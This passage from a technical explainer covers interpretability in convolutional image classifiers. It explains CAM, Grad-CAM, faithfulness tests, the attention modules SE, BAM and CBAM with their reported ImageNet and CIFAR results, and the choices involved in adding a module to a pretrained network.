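# Built-in interpretability through attention bottlenecks in image classifiers

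## How a convolutional classifier decides, and what it means to show where

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, for example a thousand kinds of animal and object. Convolutional neural networks compute these scores by sliding small learned filters over the picture in layer after layer. They classify well, but the score alone doesn't explain the decision. To find out which part of a photograph produced the answer "wolf", one can compute an explanation from outside the finished network, or build the network so that one of its own intermediate results shows where the answer came from. An attention bottleneck is a module meant to provide such a result. It assigns a weight to each region of the picture, and the later layers receive only the weighted features. If the weights really restrict what those layers can use, the map of weights explains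 the decision without a separate method.

Knowing which part of an image led to a decision matters because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network to tell wolves from huskies on photographs where every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The network's accuracy was good, but it labelled huskies in snow as wolves, and an explanation map highlighted the snow.

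### One image through ResNet-50

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became a default architecture for comparisons in image classification. They trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes for training and another 50,000 for validation.

The input image is 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer applies 64 filters at every second position, which gives a grid of 112 × 112 cells, each holding a vector of 64 numbers. A pooling step then reduces the grid to 56 × 56. Four stages of convolutional blocks follow. The first produces 56 × 56 cells with 256 numbers each. Each later stage halves the grid's height and width and doubles the length of the vectors, giving 28 × 28 cells with 512 numbers, 14 × 14 with 1,024, and 7 × 7 with 2,048. A grid of vectors like this is called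 a feature map. Its cells are locations, and the entries of each vector are channels. Each of the 49 locations on the last feature map lines up with a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in the input.

Each vector also depends on pixels outside its own patch. The receptive field of a location is the part of the input image that can influence it. This field grows with depth because every 3 × 3 filter also takes in a cell's neighbours. The filter sizes and strides that He and colleagues list give a final receptive field more than 400 pixels across, wider than the image itself. Distant pixels usually have much less effect than near ones, but in principle almost any pixel can affect any of the 49 vectors, so information from outside a marked region can reach the decision through a location inside it.

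Global average pooling then averages the 49 vectors, channel by channel, into a single vector. This vector does not preserve which location contributed what. A linear layer multiplies it by a learned weight vector for each of the 1,000 classes to give one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The convolutional layers are called the backbone, and the layers that turn pooled features into class scores are called the head.

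Few people train a backbone from scratch for a new task. They usually start with one that has been pretrained on a large general data set such as ImageNet, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, usually with a new head. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on only 2,040 images of 102 kinds of flower and reached between 97.5% and 97.9% accuracy. A designer who adds an attention module to a pretrained classifier can freeze the existing weights, or hold them fixed, and train only the module. The module's map then concerns the original features, whereas training the whole network along with the module produces a map that concerns a changed network.

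### Recovering the location: CAM and Grad-CAM

Averaging discards position, but with a linear head the loss is easy to undo. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built class activation mapping (CAM) on this observation. Let $f_k(i)$ be the value of channel $k$ at location $i$, let $N$ be the number of locations (49 here), and let $w_k^c$ be the head's weight for channel $k$ and class $c$. The class score is

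$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_i f_k(i) \right).$$

Both operations are sums, so their order does not matter:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i M_c(i).$$

The inner sum $M_c(i)$ is the score that the head would give to the vector at location $i$ on its own. The class score is the average of these 49 local scores. If the local score for "hen" is 98 at one location and 0 at the other 48, the score for "hen" is 2, and all of it comes from that one location. A bias term would add a constant with no location, but Zhou and colleagues set theirs to zero. The local scores, laid out as a grid and enlarged to the size of the image, form the class activation map. Each class has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map marked the round upper part and the "palace" map marked the flat lower part.

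The decomposition is exact only as far back as the last feature map. Enlarging the map to the size of the image assumes that each location represents the patch of pixels beneath it, which is only approximately true because a location's receptive field extends beyond that patch.

The calculation works on an unmodified ResNet-50. Two older networks, AlexNet and VGGnet, had to be modified first, which made them less accurate. They had several fully connected layers between the feature map and the scores, which Zhou and colleagues replaced with a 1,024-channel convolutional layer, pooling and a linear head before fine-tuning the networks. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. GoogLeNet already avoided the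 fully connected layers, but Zhou and colleagues removed some of its late layers to get a finer 14 × 14 map, and its error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the rebuilding. A nonlinear head has no single weight $w_k^c$ for each channel, so they substitute a gradient: how much the class score changes for a small change in channel $k$, averaged over the locations. The map is then

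$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i)}, \qquad L_c(i) = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(i)\right).$$

Grad-CAM takes the maximum with zero to drop locations that count against the class. With a pooled linear head, the gradient at every location is $w_k^c / N$, so the weighted sum is CAM times a constant, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant. With any other head, the gradient is a linear approximation around the image's features, and the map no longer adds up to the score, but the classifier stays unchanged. VGG-16 kept its error of 30.4%, against 33.4% for the version rebuilt for CAM, and Grad-CAM located objects about as well. The map is still coarse. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) gives its size as 7 × 7 for a ResNet before bilinear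 interpolation, which produces the smooth contours of a typical heatmap.

### Post hoc and built-in explanation

Grad-CAM is a post hoc explanation of a trained classifier. It plays no part in the classifier's decisions, so removing it would leave every prediction unchanged. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) is also post hoc and was designed for networks whose internals are inaccessible. It applies many random masks to the image one at a time, records the class score for each, and averages the masks, weighted by their scores.

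CAM is a borderline case because the prediction doesn't require the map, but the map's entries are the terms that the head adds up. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues group CAM with Grad-CAM, among the methods that send a signal back through the network, and use "intrinsic" for components that are trained together with the classifier.

An attention module is intrinsic in that sense. It computes a weight $a(i)$ for each location, and in the simplest design the head receives the weighted sum of the features in place of their average:

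$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_i a(i)\, f_k(i) = \sum_i a(i)\, M_c(i).$$

If every weight is $1/N$, the formula reduces to ordinary global average pooling. Otherwise, the attention map affects the decision. A location's contribution is its weight times its local score, so the attention map alone shows how much each location could contribute, but not how much it did. A location with a large weight adds almost nothing if its local score is near zero, and one with a small weight can still add a lot if its score is very large.

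Soft attention weights can take any value between zero and one, and often come from a softmax that makes them sum to one. Every location still contributes to the head's input, if only slightly. Soft attention is easy to train with gradient descent because a small change in a weight changes the score a little. Hard attention uses only zeros and ones, so the map is a mask, and a location with weight zero contributes nothing from that point on. This supports a much stronger claim about what the head used. But a jump from zero to one has no useful gradient, so designers have to train hard attention with random sampling or a smooth substitute.

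### What "bottleneck" means

The word "bottleneck" has three senses in this literature, and only one concerns explanation. In ResNet-50, a bottleneck is a building block that narrows the channels to save computation. In the first stage, for example, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3 × 3 convolution works on the 64, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores 256. A shortcut connection carries the block's input around the narrow part and adds it to the output, so the information does not have to fit through the 64 channels.

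The "bottleneck" in Bottleneck Attention Module (BAM, 2018) refers to the point in the network just before the feature map shrinks.

In "attention bottleneck," the word "bottleneck" means a limit the module places on which locations, or how much information, can reach the decision. A network can contain both other kinds of bottleneck and still let information from every location reach the decision.

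### Measuring the cost in accuracy

A limit on information will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. Measuring the loss requires a matched baseline, which is the same network without the module, trained or fine-tuned on the same data with the same recipe (training length, learning rate, random distortions of the training images and so on). A figure from an older paper is not a suitable baseline, because the recipe alone can change accuracy by several points. Wightman and colleagues trained an unmodified ResNet-50 to 80.4% on ImageNet, 4.3 points above the version distributed with the PyTorch software library, which reaches 76.1%.

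They also trained SE-ResNet-50, which is ResNet-50 with added channel attention, meaning modules that weight the channels instead of the locations. Whether the modules help depends on the recipe:

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | SE-ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reference results | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| 100 passes over the data | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| 300 passes | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| 600 passes | 80.4% | 80.0% |

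Accuracy also depends on the random seed. Over 100 runs of the 300-pass recipe that differed only in the seed, ResNet-50 scored between 79.50% and 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so a lead of 0.3 points between two single runs is weak evidence that one model is better.

Training two networks with the same recipe can still favour one of them. With a recipe tuned for ResNet-50, that network reached 79.9% accuracy, against 79.6% for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. With a recipe tuned for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 fell to 79.2% and DeiT-S reached 80.4%. When a designer adds a module to a pretrained network and fine-tunes it, the baseline needs the same extra fine-tuning, or gains from longer training will be mistaken for gains from the module.

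### Testing a map

An explanation is faithful when it correctly shows what the decision depended on. In their university lecture *Interpretability*, Krishna and Kamath (2026) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which requires only that the explanation make sense. They cite experiments in which many post hoc methods produced much the same maps after researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones. Such maps can look plausible, but they cannot reflect what the network learned. Built-in attention can also give unfaithful explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) found several cases in language tasks where shuffling the attention weights barely changed the output.

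Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness by covering patches of an image, recording how much the class score changed, and comparing the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking in the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. These numbers are consistent with their conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful than CAM, but both correlations are low. CAM's is low even though its map adds up exactly to the class score, probably because CAM divides the score among locations of the feature map, while covering a patch changes pixels, and one pixel can affect many locations.

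Petsiuk and colleagues defined two common tests that are also based on covering pixels. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A good map makes this probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

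Both tests have to fill the removed area with something, and the probability may change simply because the result resembles no training image. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred picture. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two tests can also disagree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that for one method a finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper favours deletion, which at least starts from the real image. Neither test can show that the weights have the right size, because both use only the order of the pixels.

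In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box or outline that a person drew around the object, and the final score is the share of maps that hit. The rest of the map doesn't affect the score, so a map with one well-placed peak and nonsense everywhere else still counts as a hit. When the object fills most of the frame, almost any point is a hit.

Overlap tests use more of the map. The tester keeps the part above a threshold and compares it with the object's outline or box, typically by dividing the area they share by their combined area. The tester is free to choose the threshold. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15%.

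Neither the pointing game nor overlap can establish faithfulness, because both compare the map with a person's prior judgement of where the evidence should be. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map marks the road and fails. Testing whether the road mattered requires an intervention. Krishna and Kamath describe a case in which Grad-CAM maps suggested that a network identified the class "carton" by watermarks, and researchers then added watermarks to other pictures to see whether the prediction changed. An outline can also mislead when the network does use the object. In Zhou and colleagues' examples of hens and briards, a breed of dog, the maps mark the animal's head. Such a map scores poorly against an outline of the whole body, even if the head was all the network needed.

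## Attention modules built to raise accuracy, 2017 to 2018

Researchers added attention modules to image classifiers in 2017 and 2018 to reduce errors, and maps of where the network found its evidence were at most a by-product. Four designs from those years are the Residual Attention Network, squeeze-and-excitation, the Bottleneck Attention Module (BAM) and the Convolutional Block Attention Module (CBAM). Such a module can explain a decision only if a low weight keeps a location's features out of that decision, and this is not the case in any of the four. The papers measure success by top-1 error, so lower figures are better.

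### The Residual Attention Network

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification*, built networks that repeatedly split into two branches. The trunk branch produces features using a sequence of ordinary convolutional blocks. The second branch computes what they call a mask, a grid that gives each of those features a weight anywhere between zero and one.

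The second branch needs information from the rest of the picture to weight a location sensibly. It gets this by shrinking its input, to 7 × 7 cells for ImageNet images, with repeated max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. It then enlarges the result by interpolation, and a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, brings every value between zero and one. Wang and colleagues tested this layout on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in 10 classes. A network with a 56-layer trunk had an error of 5.52%, compared with 6.48% when the second branch used the same amount of computation without any shrinking.

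The obvious way to apply the weights is to multiply, $H = M F$. This worked badly in deep networks. Error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.89% to 5.35% as the trunk grew from 56 to 92 layers, then rose to 7.18% at 164 layers. Multiplying by numbers below one again and again shrinks the features: ten weights of 0.5 in a row leave less than a thousandth of the original value. Wang and colleagues measured the average size of the features in the 164-layer network and found that it had almost vanished by the second stage. They also suspected that the weights disturbed the shortcut connections that make very deep ResNets trainable. Their remedy was to add the unweighted features back:

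$$H = (1 + M)\,F.$$

With this change, error fell steadily with depth, from 5.52% at 56 layers to 4.31% at 164.

The factor $1 + M$ lies between one and two, so features at a location with weight zero pass through at full strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that features can therefore bypass the weighting branch, which weakens its ability to select among them. The tradeoff is worthwhile for accuracy, but an attention bottleneck needs to block locations with weight zero.

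The attention weights in Wang and colleagues' network are hard to read as a map, because each channel has its own set. A feature map of 14 × 14 locations with 1,024 channels gets about 200,000 weights, while a single map shared by all channels would have 196. Wang and colleagues also tried two restricted versions. Normalising the values within each channel, which they call spatial attention, gave an error of 6.33%, and normalising across channels at each location gave 6.24%. The unrestricted version had the lowest error, 5.52%.

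One of Wang and colleagues' arguments for the design doesn't hold after the change to $1 + M$. When trained with deliberately wrong labels, a network with a 92-layer trunk made fewer errors than a 164-layer ResNet (7.27% against 8.35% at a noise level of 50%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to $M$ also multiplying the gradient that updates the trunk, so that a low weight can shield the trunk from a wrong label. But they derive this for the plain product, and the network they tested multiplies the gradient by $1 + M$, which never drops below one.

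On ImageNet, the 56-layer Residual Attention Network had an error of 21.76%, against 22.16% for ResNet-152, with about half as many parameters (31.9 million against 60.2 million). The two networks also differ in depth and layout, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. A matched baseline would have been the same trunk without the weighting branches.

### Squeeze-and-excitation

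Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, took a much cheaper route and weighted only the channels. Their block first averages each channel over all $N$ locations (the squeeze), then feeds the averages through two small fully connected layers to get one weight per channel (the excitation), and finally multiplies:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_k(i), \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde f_k(i) = s_k\, f_k(i).$$

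ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix $W_1$ reduces the $C$ channel averages to $C/r$ numbers, where $r$ is the reduction ratio, and $W_2$ expands them back to $C$. The block produces no spatial map, since $s_k$ is the same at every location. But BAM and CBAM both contain a version of it, and it accounts for most of CBAM's gain in accuracy.

Hu and colleagues added a block to each of ResNet-50's 16 residual units, on the convolutional branch just before it joins the shortcut. With a reduction ratio of $r = 16$, the blocks add about 2.5 million parameters to the network's 25 million and very little computation. Raising $r$ from 2 to 16 cut the parameter count from 45.7 million to 28.1 million and kept the error between 22.25% and 22.29%. At $r = 32$ the error rose to 22.72%, still below the 23.30% of the unmodified network trained the same way.

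Hu and colleagues also tested a version without the averaging step, in which each location computed its own channel weights from its own features. Error rose from 22.28% to 22.93%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving every location a summary of the entire image. They then inspected the weights in a trained network. Early blocks assigned nearly the same weights to every class, later blocks assigned different weights to different classes, and in one block of the last stage most weights were close to one. A weight of one leaves its channel unchanged. Consistent with this, removing the blocks from the last stage raised top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is missing from the five highest scores) by less than 0.1 percentage points.

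### BAM: two branches and a sum

In *BAM*, Park, Woo and colleagues (2018) combined channel weights with location weights in one module and placed it only where the network is about to shrink the feature map. ResNet-50 has three such points, after the first, second and third stages, where the feature map of an ImageNet image has 56 × 56, 28 × 28 and 14 × 14 locations. No module follows the last stage, so three more convolutional blocks process the features between the last BAM and the head.

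The module receives a feature map $F$ with $C$ channels and works in two parallel branches. The channel branch closely follows squeeze-and-excitation. It averages each channel over all locations, and a small network with $C/r$ hidden units turns the averages into one score per channel:

$$M_c(F) = \mathrm{BN}\big(W_1(W_0\,\mathrm{AvgPool}(F) + b_0) + b_1\big).$$

BN is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using their mean and spread. It keeps the scores of the two branches on comparable scales.

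The spatial branch produces one score per location through four convolutions:

$$M_s(F) = \mathrm{BN}\big(f_3^{1\times1}(f_2^{3\times3}(f_1^{3\times3}(f_0^{1\times1}(F))))\big).$$

The first convolution is 1 × 1 and compresses the $C$ channels to $C/r$. Two 3 × 3 convolutions then combine information from surrounding locations, and a final 1 × 1 convolution reduces the result to one number per location. The 3 × 3 convolutions are dilated, so the nine points each filter reads are spread apart. With a dilation value of 4, the points lie four cells apart and span 9 × 9 cells. Two such layers in a row span 17 × 17, whereas two ordinary 3 × 3 layers would span only 5 × 5. Dilation adds no parameters, but the filters skip the cells between the points. On the 14 × 14 map, the score of a central location draws directly on only nine of the 196 locations, spaced four cells apart.

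The module copies the channel scores to every location and the location scores to every channel, adds them, and applies a sigmoid. It multiplies the features by the result and adds the original features back:

$$M(F) = \sigma\big(M_c(F) + M_s(F)\big), \qquad F' = F + F \cdot M(F).$$

As in the Residual Attention Network, the effective multiplier ranges from one to two, so a single BAM can change the balance between two locations by at most a factor of two and can't remove either. A location's weight also varies by channel. If a patch of background has a location score of −2, its weight is $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ in a channel that scores 0 and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ in a channel that scores +4, which gives multipliers of 1.12 and 1.88. Drawing one map from these weights requires averaging over channels, which hides such differences.

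Park and colleagues chose the settings by experimenting on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. ResNet-50 without the module had an error of 21.49%.

| What they varied | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Dilation 1, 2, 4, 6 | 20.47%, 20.28%, **20.00%**, 20.08% |
| Reduction ratio 4, 8, 16, 32 | 20.46%, 20.56%, **20.00%**, 21.24% |
| Channel branch only, spatial branch only | 21.29%, 21.24% |
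| Both branches, joined by maximum, product, sum | 20.28%, 20.21%, **20.00%** |

The strongest of these results supports using both branches, since either branch alone gained about a quarter of a point and the two together gained a point and a half. The other choices rest on smaller differences. Accuracy at dilation 4 and dilation 6 differs by eight of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy shows no clear trend across reduction ratios, and Park and colleagues attribute the worse results at 4 and 8 to overfitting. According to their supplement, all experiments used one fixed random seed, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of a small difference is due to chance.

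Placement had a larger effect. Putting the module inside every convolutional block of ResNet-50, instead of only at the three points where the map shrinks, raised the error to 20.88% and the parameter count from 24.07 million to 28.98 million. Two of the three other architectures tested also did better with the module only where the map shrinks. The exception, PreResNet-110, did better with a module in every block (21.29% error against 21.96%). To check whether any extra layers would have helped as much, Park and colleagues added ordinary residual blocks to ResNet-50 at the same three points. This gave an error of 21.02% and used more parameters than BAM.

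The full module adds 0.36 million parameters to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an increase of about 1.4%. Counting the weights in the equations shows that roughly three quarters of the added parameters belong to the third module, because its feature map has the most channels.

### CBAM: one step after the other

The same four researchers published CBAM in the same year, with a different arrangement. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, apply channel attention first and compute the spatial weights from the features that result:

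$$F' = M_c(F)\cdot F, \qquad F'' = M_s(F')\cdot F'.$$

For the channel weights they summarise each channel twice, by its average and by its maximum over all locations. Both summaries go through the same small network, and a sigmoid follows their sum:

$$M_c(F) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{AvgPool}(F)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{MaxPool}(F))\big).$$

The average reflects how common a feature is across the image, while the maximum registers a feature that is strong in only one place.

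The spatial weights use the same two summaries in the other direction. At each location the module takes the average and the maximum over all channels, which gives two grids of numbers. It stacks them and passes a single 7 × 7 filter over the pair:

$$M_s(F') = \sigma\big(f^{7\times7}([\mathrm{AvgPool}(F');\ \mathrm{MaxPool}(F')])\big).$$

This filter has only 98 weights, 49 for each grid. Unlike BAM, CBAM has one weight per location, shared by all channels, and adds nothing back inside the module, so a spatial weight of zero erases that location from $F''$.

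A spatial weight of zero does not erase a location's features from the network, because CBAM sits inside the residual blocks. Woo and colleagues put one module in every block, after the convolutions and before the shortcut joins, so a block with input $x$ ends with the sum $x + F''$, where $F''$ is the module's output. A zero weight removes what the block would have added at that location, but the shortcut still carries forward the features from earlier blocks. ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks and therefore 16 spatial maps at four resolutions, and none of them limits what the head receives in the way a single mask before the head would.

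Woo and colleagues ran their ablations on ImageNet, where their unmodified ResNet-50 had an error of 24.56%:

| Module in ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 24.56% |
| Channel, average only (squeeze-and-excitation) | 23.14% |
| Channel, maximum only | 23.20% |
| Channel, both summaries | 22.80% |
| Channel, then spatial with a 3 × 3 filter | 22.68% |
| Channel, then spatial with a 7 × 7 filter (CBAM) | 22.66% |
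| Spatial, then channel | 22.78% |
| Channel and spatial in parallel | 22.95% |

Channel attention provides 1.76 points of CBAM's 1.90-point accuracy gain on this network. Spatial attention, the part that produces a map of the image, adds only the remaining 0.14. Woo and colleagues write that every arrangement of the two parts beats channel attention alone, but they compare with squeeze-and-excitation, which has an error of 23.14%. The parallel arrangement is worse than their own channel module, which has an error of 22.80%.

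The choice of order and filter size rests on differences just as small. A gap of 0.12 or 0.14 points between two single runs could easily be chance if the random seed mattered as much in 2018 as it did in the runs of Wightman and colleagues, where the standard deviation was 0.10 points. *Revisiting the Ordering of Channel and Spatial Attention* (2026) finds that the order of the two steps has always been based on experience and lacks a scientific basis.

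The survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) also objects that a single convolution may give the spatial part too small a receptive field. This applies mainly to the early stages. The 7 × 7 filter covers one sixty-fourth of a 56 × 56 map, but when centred on the last map, which is 7 × 7, it covers the whole map.

### Results against the baselines

Hu and colleagues state that they trained from scratch. The BAM and CBAM papers describe training the module and backbone together for 90 passes over ImageNet, the same schedule as the baselines, and mention pretrained networks only in their object-detection experiments. The ResNet-50 with CBAM and the plain ResNet-50 beside it in the table are therefore different networks, with different features throughout.

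The BAM and CBAM papers report identical baseline error rates, so their ImageNet results can be compared. The squeeze-and-excitation figures come from Woo and colleagues' own runs.

| Network | Unmodified | Squeeze-and-excitation | BAM | CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.60% | 29.41% | 28.88% | 29.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.56% | 23.14% | 24.02% | 22.66% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.38% | 22.35% | 22.44% | 21.51% |
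| ResNeXt-50 | 22.85% | 21.91% | 22.56% | 21.92% |
| MobileNet | 31.39% | 29.97% | 30.58% | 29.01% |

Liao, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow*, cite accuracies of 75.44% for ResNet-50, 75.98% with BAM and 77.34% with CBAM, which are gains of 0.54 and 1.90 percentage points. These accuracies match the error rates of 24.56%, 24.02% and 22.66% in the original papers.

Every module improved every network in the table, which is unlikely to be the result of single-seed noise alone. But the ranking of the modules varies. BAM did best on ResNet-18, while CBAM improved ResNeXt-50 no more than squeeze-and-excitation did. CBAM also adds more parameters than BAM because it needs a channel network in every block. ResNet-50 grows to 28.09 million parameters with CBAM and to 25.92 million with BAM.

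BAM looks stronger on CIFAR-100. It reduced ResNet-50's error from 21.49% to 20.00%, matching an unmodified ResNet-101, which has nearly twice as many parameters. The smaller ResNeXt-29's error fell from 18.18% to 16.71%, but PreResNet-110's fell by only 0.26 points. Park and colleagues compared BAM with squeeze-and-excitation only on CIFAR-100, where BAM's error on ResNet-50 was 0.72 points lower. On ImageNet, squeeze-and-excitation leads by 0.88 points. Woo and colleagues did not test CBAM on CIFAR-100.

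### What better training did for the same network

In 2017, Hu and colleagues found that changing how a network was trained could improve accuracy about as much as adding attention. In their main comparison, they trained for 100 passes over ImageNet, and ResNet-50 had an error of 24.80% without squeeze-and-excitation and 23.29% with it. For their ablations, they trained on a fixed schedule of 270 passes and added label smoothing, which replaces the all-or-nothing target for each image with a slightly softer one. This lowered the plain network's error to 23.21%, about the same as the attention network's in the main comparison. Adding squeeze-and-excitation under the longer schedule lowered the error further, to 22.20%, but its advantage shrank from 1.5 points to 1.0.

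Later training recipes raised accuracy much further. Wightman and colleagues list the accuracy of an unmodified ResNet-50 as 75.3% with the original training, 77.0%, 78.4% and 79.5% with three later recipes, and 80.4% with their own. The 78.4% recipe, designed for the transformer DeiT, puts the plain network a point above ResNet-50 with CBAM, which reached 77.34%. Over the 2018 baseline of 75.44%, better training eventually added 5.0 points, more than two and a half times CBAM's gain and about nine times BAM's.

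Several changes to training together produced the rise. Wightman and colleagues replaced the optimiser, enlarged the batches and treated each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction. They also trained on blends of two images (Mixup) and on images with a patch pasted in from another (CutMix). Their recipe with 600 passes over the training data took 110 hours on four graphics processors, and their 100-pass recipe took 15 hours.

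It is less clear whether an attention module would improve accuracy on top of such training. Under the 600-pass recipe, squeeze-and-excitation trailed the plain network by 0.4 points on the usual validation images but led by 0.1 (68.8% against 68.7%) on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 newer test images. Wightman and colleagues had tuned the recipe for the plain network, which gave that network an advantage, and they did not train BAM or CBAM. Since CBAM's 1.90-point gain on ResNet-50 came almost entirely from channel attention, the squeeze-and-excitation result is the closest available evidence, and it gives little reason to expect the same gain under this recipe.

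### What the authors saw in their maps

Three of the four papers use pictures to argue that attention helps the network concentrate on the object, but none offers its weights as an explanation of individual predictions. In Wang and colleagues' example, an image of a hot-air balloon, the weights for a channel that responds to blue reduce its response to the sky in an early layer, and the weights for another channel emphasise the bottom of the balloon in a later layer. These maps are for individual channels and were picked as illustrations.

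Woo and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer of three networks: plain ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation, and ResNet-50 with CBAM. In their examples, the highlighted region covers the object better with CBAM, and the score for the correct class is higher. They conjecture that the accuracy gain comes from more accurate attention and less irrelevant clutter. They support this with example images but give no measurement, such as the overlap between the highlighted region and an outline of the object. Grad-CAM also explains the network post hoc, and they don't show the 16 maps of spatial weights that CBAM itself produces.

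Park and colleagues show the weights of their module, BAM. They average them over channels, enlarge the result to the size of the image, and normalise it with statistics from the whole ImageNet training set. They report that the first of the three modules filters local noise, since each of its locations draws on a field only 35 pixels wide, and that the third produces an almost black-and-white map centred on the object. They liken this gradual focusing to human perception and conclude that BAM leads the network to focus on the target.

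The pictures support only limited conclusions because of how Park and colleagues selected them. The main examples and 20 further ones are all images that the network with BAM classified correctly and the baseline got wrong. Another 10 show the reverse, including a king crab classified as corn and a desktop computer classified as a monitor. No examples show images on which both networks agree, though these must be the large majority given how close the networks' error rates are. Park and colleagues also observe that the features entering the third module are already strong around the object, so the map there may largely follow a focus that the backbone produced by itself. Liao and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. In the final layer, their maps for the networks with BAM and CBAM resemble those for plain ResNet-50.

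## Adding a module to a pretrained network and reading its map

The ImageNet results for BAM and CBAM come from networks trained with the module from the start. Repeating that training takes a lot of computation, which Pedro and Oliveira (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Attention and Self-Attention Mechanisms on the Classification*, count among the practical obstacles to using attention modules. It takes less computation to insert an untrained module into a pretrained classifier, train it on labelled images, and draw its attention weights over the picture. For example, *A novel approach towards the classification of Bone Fracture from Musculoskeletal Radiography* (2024) adds BAM to an InceptionV3 network pretrained on ImageNet. Several choices made during this process affect how much the map can explain.

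### Choosing the layer

In ResNet-50, the natural places for a module are the ends of the four stages.

| Position | Locations | Pixels per location | Blocks left before the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 13 |
| After stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 9 |
| After stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 3 |
| After stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 0 |

A map from an early stage has high spatial resolution, but its features describe only edges and textures within a small window. The module can therefore tell fur from a smooth wall but can hardly tell a dog from a fur coat. Later blocks also mix neighbouring locations, which the map does not show. After stage 4, the features describe whole objects, and the weights act directly on the vectors that the head pools. However, the map then has only 49 locations, and the vector at each one can draw on almost the entire image.

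Early placement may be slightly better for accuracy alone. In *Deep Features Analysis with Attention Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019) added attention to Inception-v1 at one of three depths and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10. Early attention gave 94.71%, middle 94.55% and late 94.23%, against 93.9% for the plain network. They report one figure for each position and don't state whether the network was pretrained, so these results are weak evidence for early placement in a pretrained network.

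A map meant to explain the decision belongs as late in the network as possible. BAM's standard positions are the first three in the table, so a late placement departs from its paper. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) placed a single CBAM module after the last convolutional stage and passed its output to global average pooling and a new head. No shortcut bypasses the module, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the pooled vector.

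### Initialising the module

The pretrained layers after the module were trained on features at a particular scale. If a new module's scores are all near zero, its sigmoid weights are about 0.5. Plain multiplication then roughly halves every feature, while BAM's formula, $F(1+M)$, multiplies every feature by about 1.5. Both scale all locations about equally, but either can change the predictions before training begins.

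One remedy is to start with a large bias. With a score of +5, plain multiplication gives a factor of 0.993, and with a score of −5, BAM's formula gives 1.007. The features pass through almost unchanged, but the sigmoid's slope at these scores is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 at zero, so the module receives very small gradients at first.

A module placed just before a pooled linear head can pass its scores through a softmax and start with all scores equal. Each of the 49 locations then gets a weight of 1/49, which is exactly global average pooling, so the classifier starts with its old predictions. Training can still change the weights.

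A third method adds the module's output to the original features with a learned factor that starts at zero:

$$x' = x + w\,A(x), \qquad w = 0 \text{ at the start.}$$

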